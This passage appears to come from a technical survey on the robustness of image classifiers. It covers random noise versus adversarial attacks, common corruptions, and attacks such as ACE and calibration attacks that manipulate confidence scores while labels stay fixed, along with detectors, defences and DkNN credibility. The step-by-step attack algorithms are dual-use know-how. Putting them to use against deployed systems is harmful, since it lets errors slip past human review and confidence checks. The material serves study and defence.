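Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, built a simple model in which a classifier is accurate and withstands large random perturbations but is vulnerable to adversarial attack at almost every input. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely, so in two or three dimensions the classifier would do little better than guessing.

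In high dimensions it is nearly perfect, because of an effect called concentration of measure. A quantity that depends a little on each of many random coordinates hardly varies, and as a result almost all the points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to any flat surface through its centre. With n = 3,072, a random point typically lies only 0.018 from such a surface. If ε = 0.1, nearly every point is therefore about 0.1 from the boundary, give or take 0.018. Three things follow when the points fill the balls evenly:

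1. The classifier is accurate. A point on the wrong side would have to be more than five standard deviations from its usual place. The error rate is at most ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2), or about one in ten million.
2. Almost every point is open to attack. A perturbation of length 0.2, straight towards the boundary, fails for at most about one point in ten million.
3. Noise rarely changes the label. Random perturbations of length up to 1, five times as long as the attack, typically move a point only 0.018 towards or away from the boundary. They cause an error in at most about 2% of cases.

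The attack is also easy to find because the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary. A perturbation that moves one point at least 0.2 past the boundary will almost certainly move another random point of the same class across it.

Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. For each test image whose label a gradient attack could change, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, each up to some multiple of the attack's length. The last three columns of the table give the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation changed the label. The first three rows are medians over two-class tasks.

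| Data | Images open to attack | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The theory predicts the direction of these results but not their size. With a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack should cross it about once in 70 million tries on CIFAR-10, so at least one of 2,000 tries should succeed for about one image in 35,000. In the experiment, at least one succeeded for 40.6% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary because it searched along a single gradient direction. If the true distance were half as large, about 0.3%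 of the random samples would cross, so 2,000 tries would produce several successes. Boundaries that bend towards the image could also make crossings more frequent.

The paradox disappears if there is no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls whose flat faces touch at the boundary. A fixed share of random perturbations then changes the label however high the dimension, and for perturbations of length up to 1 that share is at least 12%. A small gap makes the classifier robust to random noise, but it also means that testing with noise won't reveal the nearby errors.

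### From errors in noise to the nearest attack

Noise large enough to cause some errors does reveal something about attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to every input value. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are misclassified, the nearest error lies at an L2 distance of

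−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For μ = 1%, the distance is 2.33σ. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it does determine the length of the noise, which is typically σ√n. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a typical noise sample has length 388σ, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than the noisy copies are. On a CIFAR image with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at 0.23 and a typical noisy copy at 5.54.

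The formula also shows why reducing a classifier's errors under random noise makes it only a little safer from attack. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to find the error nearest to the image. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as expected from the networks' performance in noise.

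When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". For a flat boundary, the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, roughly in line with the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that class. But an attack that could choose any wrong class found a different error at only 0.024. The errors that noise produces may therefore belong to a class whose boundary is not the nearest one.

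A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No shape puts errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat boundary does. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so it doesn't give the distance from the clean image to an error.

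The flat-boundary assumption fails most clearly for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The network withstood small L-infinity attacks, but its accuracy in noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Such a network can become robust by learning to turn each pixel pure black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Their CIFAR-10 network also departed from the formula, but in the safer direction, with errors further away than its performance in noise would predict. Ford and colleagues found more complicated boundaries in some slices even around an ordinary network.

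### What a noise test can establish

Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image 2,000 times and the label never changes. By the rule of three, the true error rate under this noise is then below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is therefore at least 3.0σ away. For a CIFAR image, the noise has a length of about 55σ, but the test rules out attacks only up to 3.0σ. A million trials without an error would raise this limit to just 4.5σ.

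Training on larger noise can protect against larger perturbations, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on noisy test images was 62.2%.

Sutton and colleagues argue that the number of random samples needed to find adversarial weaknesses grows exponentially with the dimension n. This is true if the noise has a fixed total length. If the noise in each pixel has a fixed standard deviation σ, the total length grows with √n, and the chance of crossing a flat boundary depends only on the input's distance from the boundary divided by σ. Noise with σ = 0.1 will cross a boundary at distance 0.23 about once in 100 tries in any dimension, while noise with σ = 0.01 will practically never cross it. A report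 that a model is "stable under noise" therefore means little unless it gives σ, the number of samples and the error rate.

Researchers still use noise alone to measure robustness. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the test inputs. For classifiers, they compute the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label) in each trial and take the 95th percentile as their measure. It treats the network as a black box and captures changes in confidence as well as in the predicted label. This makes it useful where the threat is sensor error, but it doesn't bound the harm an attacker could do with perturbations of the same size.

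Noise also offers a quick way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to an attacker, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. A real defence should usually improve it, although the MNIST network shows that this is not certain. Researchers disagree about whether training with noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attack, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of attackable images and a large loss of accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which a later section covers, uses noise to obtain guarantees, but they apply to a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

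### What noise does to confidence in the linear model

When noise changes a label, it usually moves the input only just across the boundary. In the linear model, ignoring the limits on pixel values, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.31 gives about 1% of noisy copies the wrong label. Among these copies, z is about −0.3 on average, which gives 57% confidence in the wrong class, compared with 94% for the attack with a budget of 8/255. A threshold on confidence would catch most of these random errors but miss the attack.

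Ford and colleagues saw something similar in a CIFAR-10 network, where two random errors in one slice were both very close to the boundary. An attacker can move the image further past the boundary. In another slice, PGD found an error with 61% confidence, and moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction raised the confidence to 99%.

Larger noise removes the warning. As σ grows, z spreads out in both directions, and more of its values lie far from zero, where confidence is high. The linear model shows the change:

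| Standard deviation of z | Noisy copies with the correct label | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 0.86 | 99% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.90 |

Confidence falls slightly at first. Accuracy then drops to the same level at a standard deviation of 2, but this match is a coincidence. At higher noise levels, confidence rises while accuracy keeps falling. The noise in the last row is far beyond the range of real pixels, so that row is an illustration of a mechanism, not a prediction of what a camera would produce.

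### Blur, fog and other common corruptions

Many everyday changes to an image are correlated across pixels. Fog lightens whole regions and blur removes detail everywhere, so their effects need not cancel. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

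Ford and colleagues found that the accuracy of ordinary networks depends heavily on the type and severity of the corruption. On clean images, the ImageNet network was 75.9% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was about 95% accurate.

| Accuracy at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, low contrast | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet, fog | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |
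| CIFAR-10, low contrast | 94.7% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 76.6% |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on some other corruptions and reduced it on others. It raised the ImageNet network's average accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise and from 26.4% to 39.4% on frosted-glass blur. But it lowered average accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%, and accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 9.7% to 2.8%. Even JPEG compression reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise, from 57% when it received the images directly to 10% when it read them from compressed files. It labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, but labelled the compressed version, which looks almost the same to a person, "submarine" with 52% confidence.

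In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy. They applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to the test sets of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each set. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, replacing growing shares of its categorical inputs with random values. They compared the plain softmax with temperature scaling fitted on clean data, and with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted versions, so a quarter of them had an ECE above the last figure.

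| Task and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, plain softmax | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements, plain softmax | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
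| Advertisements, temperature scaling | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Advertisements, ensemble | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

On the image tasks, confidence roughly matched accuracy under mild corruption if the scores had been calibrated or averaged over an ensemble. As severity increased, accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method. Temperature scaling became less well calibrated than the ensemble because a temperature fitted on clean images is too low once corruption makes the same margin less reliable. An ECE of 28.8% that came entirely from overconfidence would mean, for example, 60% accuracy with a mean confidence of about 89%. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration under corruption worse than no adjustment.

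Good results on clean data usually did not carry over to corrupted or shifted data. On MNIST, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights had the lowest clean accuracy, but its probabilities remained the most reliable when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and severe corruption. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's advantage.

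These measurements come from 2019 networks. Newer architectures that are better calibrated on clean images may also behave better under corruption, but clean-image scores alone can't show whether they do. In Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner's *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), most of the methods compared had an ECE between 1% and 2% on clean CIFAR-10 images. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling also gave well-calibrated scores on clean images, yet its ECE reached 18% or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. Anyone who expects fog or blur in use needs labelled examples of those conditions to check the confidence scores and, if they are wrong, refit the temperature.

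## Can an attacker change the confidence without changing the answer?

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted label. An accuracy test compares only predicted labels with true ones, so it gives the same result before and after such an attack. A company that monitors its model's accuracy for signs of tampering would miss the attack, even if wrong predictions now had higher confidence than correct ones.

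These attacks can also use smaller perturbations than ordinary attacks, because no image has to cross the decision boundary. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, suppose one image is correctly classified with 88% confidence (z = 2.0) and another is misclassified with 60% confidence (z = −0.4). Changing the first image's label takes a change of about 3.3/255 to each input value. A change of 1.3/255 per value to both images can lower confidence in the first prediction and raise it in the second until both are at 77%. With any larger change, the model is more confident in the wrong prediction than in the correct one.

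### ACE: reversing the order of the scores

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted label's softmax probability with respect to every input value, and keep only the signs.
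2. If the prediction is correct, move every value by ε against its sign, which lowers the confidence. If the prediction is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction of its sign, which raises the confidence.
3. Check the label. If it has changed, go back to the original image, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

In the white-box version, the attacker gets the gradient from the target model. In the black-box version, the attacker gets it from ten ResNet-50 networks they run themselves, and needs only the predicted label from the target model.

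Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five ImageNet networks on all 50,000 validation images. They measured the damage by the error rate among accepted predictions (the selective risk), averaged over all acceptance rates. If the scores carried no information, this average would equal the network's ordinary error rate. The last four columns of the table give this average.

| Network | Error rate | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 |
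|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 55.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 55.3% |
| MobileNet V2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% | 57.2% |

The error rate stayed the same in every case. The white-box attack on EfficientNet raised the average selective risk to 55.3%, close to the maximum of 55.8% possible at that error rate. The maximum occurs when every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every correct one. The selective risk is then 100% until the acceptance rate reaches the error rate e, and e divided by the acceptance rate after that, which averages to e(1 + ln(1/e)). If a user had accepted only the 20% most confident predictions, almost all of them would have been wrong.

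At ε = 0.005, the black-box attack was far stronger on ResNet-50 than on the other networks, probably because the attacker's ten networks shared its architecture. A larger perturbation budget (ε) didn't always make the attack stronger. On VGG16, at acceptance rates above 60%, ε = 0.005 did more damage than ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a single large step may move some images in the wrong direction, and that several small steps might work better.

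A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255. At a tenth of that, 0.0005, Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box attack still raised EfficientNet's average selective risk to 29.2%. But a change that small is an eighth of one brightness step, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round it away, so the attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network.

ACE also works on SelectiveNet, a design with a separate output trained to decide which predictions to accept. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet accepted about 78% of clean images and misclassified 0.67% of those. At ε = 0.005, the error rate among accepted images rose to 7.7% when the attack targeted the acceptance output and to 8.3% when it targeted the softmax. Both are higher than the network's 6.5% error rate on all images, so accepting every image would have produced a lower error rate.

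The attacker's main obstacle is that using ACE requires knowing which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could estimate the true labels with another accurate model, or ignore them and favour one kind of answer. They give the example of a company that lends only to applicants whom its model approves with high confidence. Someone who wants to bankrupt the company could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal, without knowing who will repay.

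### Four attacks on calibration

ACE attacks the order of the scores, whereas the four attacks in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) are designed to make the stated confidence differ as much as possible from the actual accuracy. Let k be the label the model predicts for the clean image x, and let p_j(x + δ) be the probability of class j after the perturbation. All four attacks keep δ within the budget and require k to remain the most probable class.

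- The underconfidence attack minimises p_k(x + δ) − max_{j≠k} p_j(x + δ), the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_k(x + δ).
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the underconfidence attack on correct predictions and the overconfidence attack on wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and raises or lowers the confidence towards it.

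Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs the true labels. It pushes scores in the same directions as ACE but searches over many steps instead of taking one. The random attack produces less extreme scores, which look more natural but carry little information.

The black-box versions build on Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The attacker randomly changes a square patch of the image, gets the model's new probabilities, and keeps the change if it improves the objective without changing the label. The attacker then tries another patch, stopping when the objective falls below 0.01 or after 1,000 tries. Unlike black-box ACE, this method needs the model's probabilities as well as its label, so it won't work directly on a service that returns only labels.

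### The worst possible calibration error

A simple argument shows how large the ECE can become if the labels stay fixed. Suppose the classifier has accuracy q and K classes. The largest of K probabilities that sum to 1 can't be smaller than 1/K. A correct prediction can therefore add at most 1 − 1/K to the total gap between confidence and correctness, and a wrong prediction can add at most 1. Grouping predictions into bins can cancel some of these gaps but can't enlarge them, so

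ECE ≤ q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

The maximum miscalibration attack would reach this limit if it lowered the confidence of every correct prediction to 1/K and raised that of every wrong prediction to 1. The two groups would then fall in separate bins and nothing would cancel. (Strictly, a confidence of exactly 1/K means a tie between all the classes, so an attack that keeps the label can only come close.)

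For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.55 with two classes, 0.91 with ten and 0.991 with a hundred. High accuracy gives very little protection when there are many classes, because an attacker can make correct predictions look like guesses.

### Results on real networks

Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 images from each data set, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 12.8/255. The table gives the black-box results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three trained networks. Accuracy was 0.881 throughout.

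| Attack | Median queries | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 43 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 42 | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 43 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

On a vision transformer, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE from 0.064 to 0.616 with a median of 63 queries. It was less effective on two other data sets. The ResNet's ECE reached 0.397 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, and 0.419 on German traffic signs. Larger models generally took more queries to attack but were not consistently better calibrated afterward.

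The limit for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 is 0.991, so the attack fell well short. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of search steps, but the attack's objective seems to be a larger cause. The underconfidence attack stops once the top two classes are nearly tied, when each may still have close to half the probability. If all the wrong predictions reached a confidence of 1, the mean confidence of 0.502 implies that the correct ones averaged about 0.43, far above the minimum of 0.01. Running the attack for longer would not lower that average much, and the ECE leveled off after about 500 steps.

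Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, identify the same weakness and replace the objective with one that pushes all classes towards equal probability. They attacked graph neural networks, which use the links between items to classify them, such as payments between bank accounts. The attacker adds or removes links to the target item. A gradient attack with the older objective succeeded on 76 of 100 targets and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. Their method, which also avoids link changes likely to alter the label, succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.36.

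Full access to the model did not help Obadinma and colleagues. Their white-box attack, based on PGD, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187. The strongest gradient steps tended to change the label, so they had to discard a random part of each step, as much as 95% for the underconfidence attack. The poor result is probably due to that method, since a white-box attacker could also use the black-box search.

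### Why confidence is easier to lower than to raise

The overconfidence attack has the lowest median of the four, one query, apparently because more than half of the images already had a confidence above 0.99, the level at which the attack stops. For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues chose images with a confidence of about 80% or 90% and tried to change each image's confidence by ten percentage points. The table gives the median number of queries on CIFAR-100.

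| Model and starting confidence | To lower it | To raise it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 80% | 4 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, 90% | 6 | 31 |
| Vision transformer, 80% | 6 | 21 |
| Vision transformer, 90% | 9 | 884 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the softmax, which flattens out near 1. With two classes, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% takes a reduction of 0.8 in the margin between the logits. Raising it from 90% to 99% takes an increase of 2.4, three times as much, and reaching exactly 100% would take an infinite margin. The difference is smaller when confidence starts at 80%, where going down to 70% takes a reduction of 0.5 and going up to 90% takes an increase of 0.8. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also found that raising a Bayesian network's uncertainty was easier than lowering it.

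Raising confidence also has little effect on the ECE of an accurate model. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, the ECE equals the error rate, which is 0.119 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. On Caltech-101, where the ResNet was 96.6% accurate but only 93.6% confident on average, the overconfidence attack improved the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. The attack is still harmful because it gives the few wrong predictions the same high score as the correct ones, so a confidence threshold can no longer separate them.

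### Can existing detectors find the altered images?

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that use a network's internal features to detect attacked images. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many dimensions the neighbouring examples occupy, Mahalanobis distance measures the distance to the typical features of each class, and SpectralDefense analyses the frequencies in the feature maps. The table gives each detector's AUROC, as a percentage, for telling attacked CIFAR-100 images from clean ones. All the attacks use the black-box search on a ResNet-50.

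| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector classified about 80% of images correctly under the maximum miscalibration attack, which makes it somewhat useful but not accurate enough for routine use. If it is right 80% of the time on both clean and attacked images, and one image in a hundred has been attacked, then out of 10,000 images it would flag 80 attacked ones and 1,980 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged images would have been attacked.

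White-box attacks were easier to detect in some cases. SpectralDefense ranked images from the white-box maximum miscalibration attack correctly 99.0% of the time on traffic signs, but 64.2% of the time on Caltech-101. None of these attacks tried to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attacker might be harder to detect.

### Defences and their costs

Obadinma and colleagues then tested a range of defences against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. These are the main results on CIFAR-100, for a ResNet-50 except in the last row:

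| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline recalibration | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
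| Three robust WideResNets | 0.62–0.69 | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Recalibration improved the scores on clean images but not under attack. Temperature scaling cannot separate two classes that the attack has tied. Spline recalibration, which fits a smooth curve from the model's confidence to its actual accuracy, gave the lowest ECE before the attack and the highest after it. Its ECE after the attack was much lower for some other combinations of model and data, such as 0.071 for the vision transformer on Caltech-101.

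Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Obadinma and colleagues also designed a version that trains only on images from their own underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. It lowered accuracy less but gave less protection, even though it trained on the right kind of attack. This may be because it used the weaker white-box version of the attacks. It also has to run two ten-step attacks on every batch of training images.

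The three WideResNets came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist ordinary attacks. Their ECE rose the least, but it was high to begin with, and they misclassified between 31% and 38% of clean images. They were also designed for a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is smaller than the one used here.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers defends a model by slightly altering the scores it returns, so that an attacker's query-based search moves in the wrong direction. This hardly affects accuracy and takes little compute. It protects against attackers who learn from the returned scores, but might not stop one who computes gradients on another model, as in black-box ACE.

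Compression scaling is the other defence Obadinma and colleagues designed. It assumes that an accurate model should usually be confident, and compresses all scores into a narrow band at the top of the range. In most of their tests the band began at 0.73 or 0.80. A correct prediction can then contribute a gap of at most 0.27, which explains much of the improvement in ECE. The method needs no retraining and also did well on other data, with an ECE of 0.065 on Caltech-101 after the attack.

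Compression scaling does not solve the problem for selective prediction. It is meant to preserve the order of the scores, so if the attack placed wrong predictions above correct ones, they stay there. Obadinma and colleagues expect wrong predictions to remain near the lower end, because raising confidence is slow. That may hold for some models, but the overconfidence attack raised the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 to 0.996. Compression scaling would also give high confidence to a prediction that deserved a low score for ordinary reasons, such as a blurred image.

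Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about adversarial training. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, they argue that it narrows the range of confidence an attacker can reach. In their two-class model, ordinary training on enough data makes the output equal the true probability z. If an attacker can shift the output by β, adversarial training changes it to z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, this lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.77, so an overconfidence attack has to raise the confidence further. An underconfidence attack is also limited, because with two classes the greatest uncertainty is on the decision boundary, and a robust model keeps images from reaching it.

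This argument supports a reduction in the range but doesn't establish the size of that reduction. A label may stay the same under every perturbation within the budget but with a tiny margin, so the confidence could fall almost to 0.5. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested ACE on an EfficientNet trained with adversarial examples, using white-box attacks. At ε = 0.0005, the network's average selective risk rose to 14.5%, half the figure for the ordinary network, but at ε = 0.005 it rose to 57.0%, slightly more than for the ordinary network. The adversarial examples were used in training mainly to improve image recognition, so the result is weaker evidence about networks trained for robustness.

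Certified methods offer another approach, with guaranteed bounds on confidence, which a later section covers.

### Consequences for a system that defers to people

Consider a system that accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. Suppose it receives 1,000 images and classifies 881 of them correctly, like the ResNet on CIFAR-100. If an attack moves every score to the intended side of the threshold, the results are as follows:

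| Attack | Accepted automatically | Errors among those accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Overconfidence | 1,000 | 119 | 0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 119 | 119 | 881 |

In the last case, the person checks only correct predictions, and the system accepts every wrong one. Deferring a fixed share of predictions would limit the workload but would not catch the errors. If the system sent only the 200 least confident predictions for review, all 200 would be correct, and the 800 it accepted would contain all 119 errors. The error rate among accepted predictions would be 14.9%, higher than the 11.9% with no deferral.

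An attacker can do harm by lowering confidence, even without knowing the true labels. Ledda and colleagues describe an attack on patients' data that makes a hospital order unnecessary tests until its staff are overloaded. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a fraudster adds links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers a fraud score from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the case may now wait for manual review instead of triggering an automatic response.

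The model's owner can abuse deferral too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how an owner could train a classifier to give correct labels with artificially low confidence for a chosen group of inputs. The owner could then refuse to act on those cases and blame the model's uncertainty, and an accuracy audit would not reveal the problem. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) extends input attacks on confidence to models that answer questions about images.

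Operators can catch some of these attacks by monitoring the scores as well as the accuracy. The underconfidence attack cut the ResNet's mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, and a system under such an attack would suddenly defer far more cases. An attacker who altered only a few chosen inputs would hardly move the average. To find those inputs, an operator would have to check the true labels of some recent predictions, including ones that the system had accepted with high confidence. Retesting the model on its original clean images would not reveal an attack on the inputs, because such an attack does not change the model.

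## Does a credibility score based on training data hold up under attack?

An attacker can get a high softmax confidence by pushing up one logit at the last layer, regardless of the earlier layers. A credibility score based on training data is harder to fool, because the predicted label must also fit the training examples. The best-known such score comes from Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN). It compares an input with the training data at every layer, so an attacker has to change the result at most layers at once.

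### From neighbours to a p-value

DkNN leaves the trained network as it is and changes only the way it makes predictions:

1. Run every training example through the network and store each layer's output. This list of numbers is the layer's representation of the example.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's, as measured by the angle between them.
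3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity score.
4. Compute the same count for each calibration example with its true label.
5. Compare the input's count for each label with the calibration counts to get that label's p-value. The largest p-value gives the prediction and its credibility.

A network with four layers gives 300 neighbours for each input. If 294 of them are sixes, the nonconformity score for the label "6" is 6, the number of neighbours with a different label. On MNIST, that score corresponds to a credibility of only about 0.28, because most calibration digits have fewer than six such neighbours. Only an input with none is guaranteed a credibility of 1. Credibility depends on how the count ranks among the calibration counts, so a few neighbours can make a large difference.

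The count also ignores how far away the neighbours are. An input unlike anything in the training data would still get a credibility of 1 if its 300 nearest examples all had the same label. DkNN relies on such inputs having neighbours with mixed labels.

DkNN hardly affects accuracy on clean images. It was 99.1% accurate on MNIST, 90.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 93.6% on German traffic signs, all within 0.3 percentage points of the network alone. Its main drawbacks are storage and speed, since it must keep the whole training set and search it once per layer. Lehmann and Ebner (2022), in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, replace the search with clusters computed in advance. Their method finds the cluster an input falls into at each layer and gives the input a credibility of zero if no class appears in all of those clusters. They report similar detection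 at a much higher speed.

### Why early and late layers should disagree

The first layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and colours. A slightly altered picture of a six has nearly the same edges as the original, so most of its neighbours at the first layer should still be sixes. If the network labels it "5", its representation at the last layer must resemble that of a five, so the class of its neighbours must change somewhere between those layers.

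Suppose an input's neighbours are all sixes at the first two layers and all fives at the last two. Whether the input is labelled five or six, 150 of its 300 neighbours have a different label. Almost no calibration digit has that many mismatches, so credibility is close to zero. Softmax confidence can still be 0.99, because it is computed from the last layer alone.

Clean images also have neighbours with somewhat mixed labels at the early layers, because different classes share simple features. On traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel found that attacked images had more labels among their early-layer neighbours than clean images did. The calibration set shows how much disagreement among neighbours is normal.

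### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel first tried inputs that belonged to none of the classes and inputs that they had rotated by 45 degrees. The first kind included NotMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in the same format as the MNIST digits.

| Network and input | Mean softmax confidence | Mean DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, NotMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST network, rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
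| SVHN network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN network, rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

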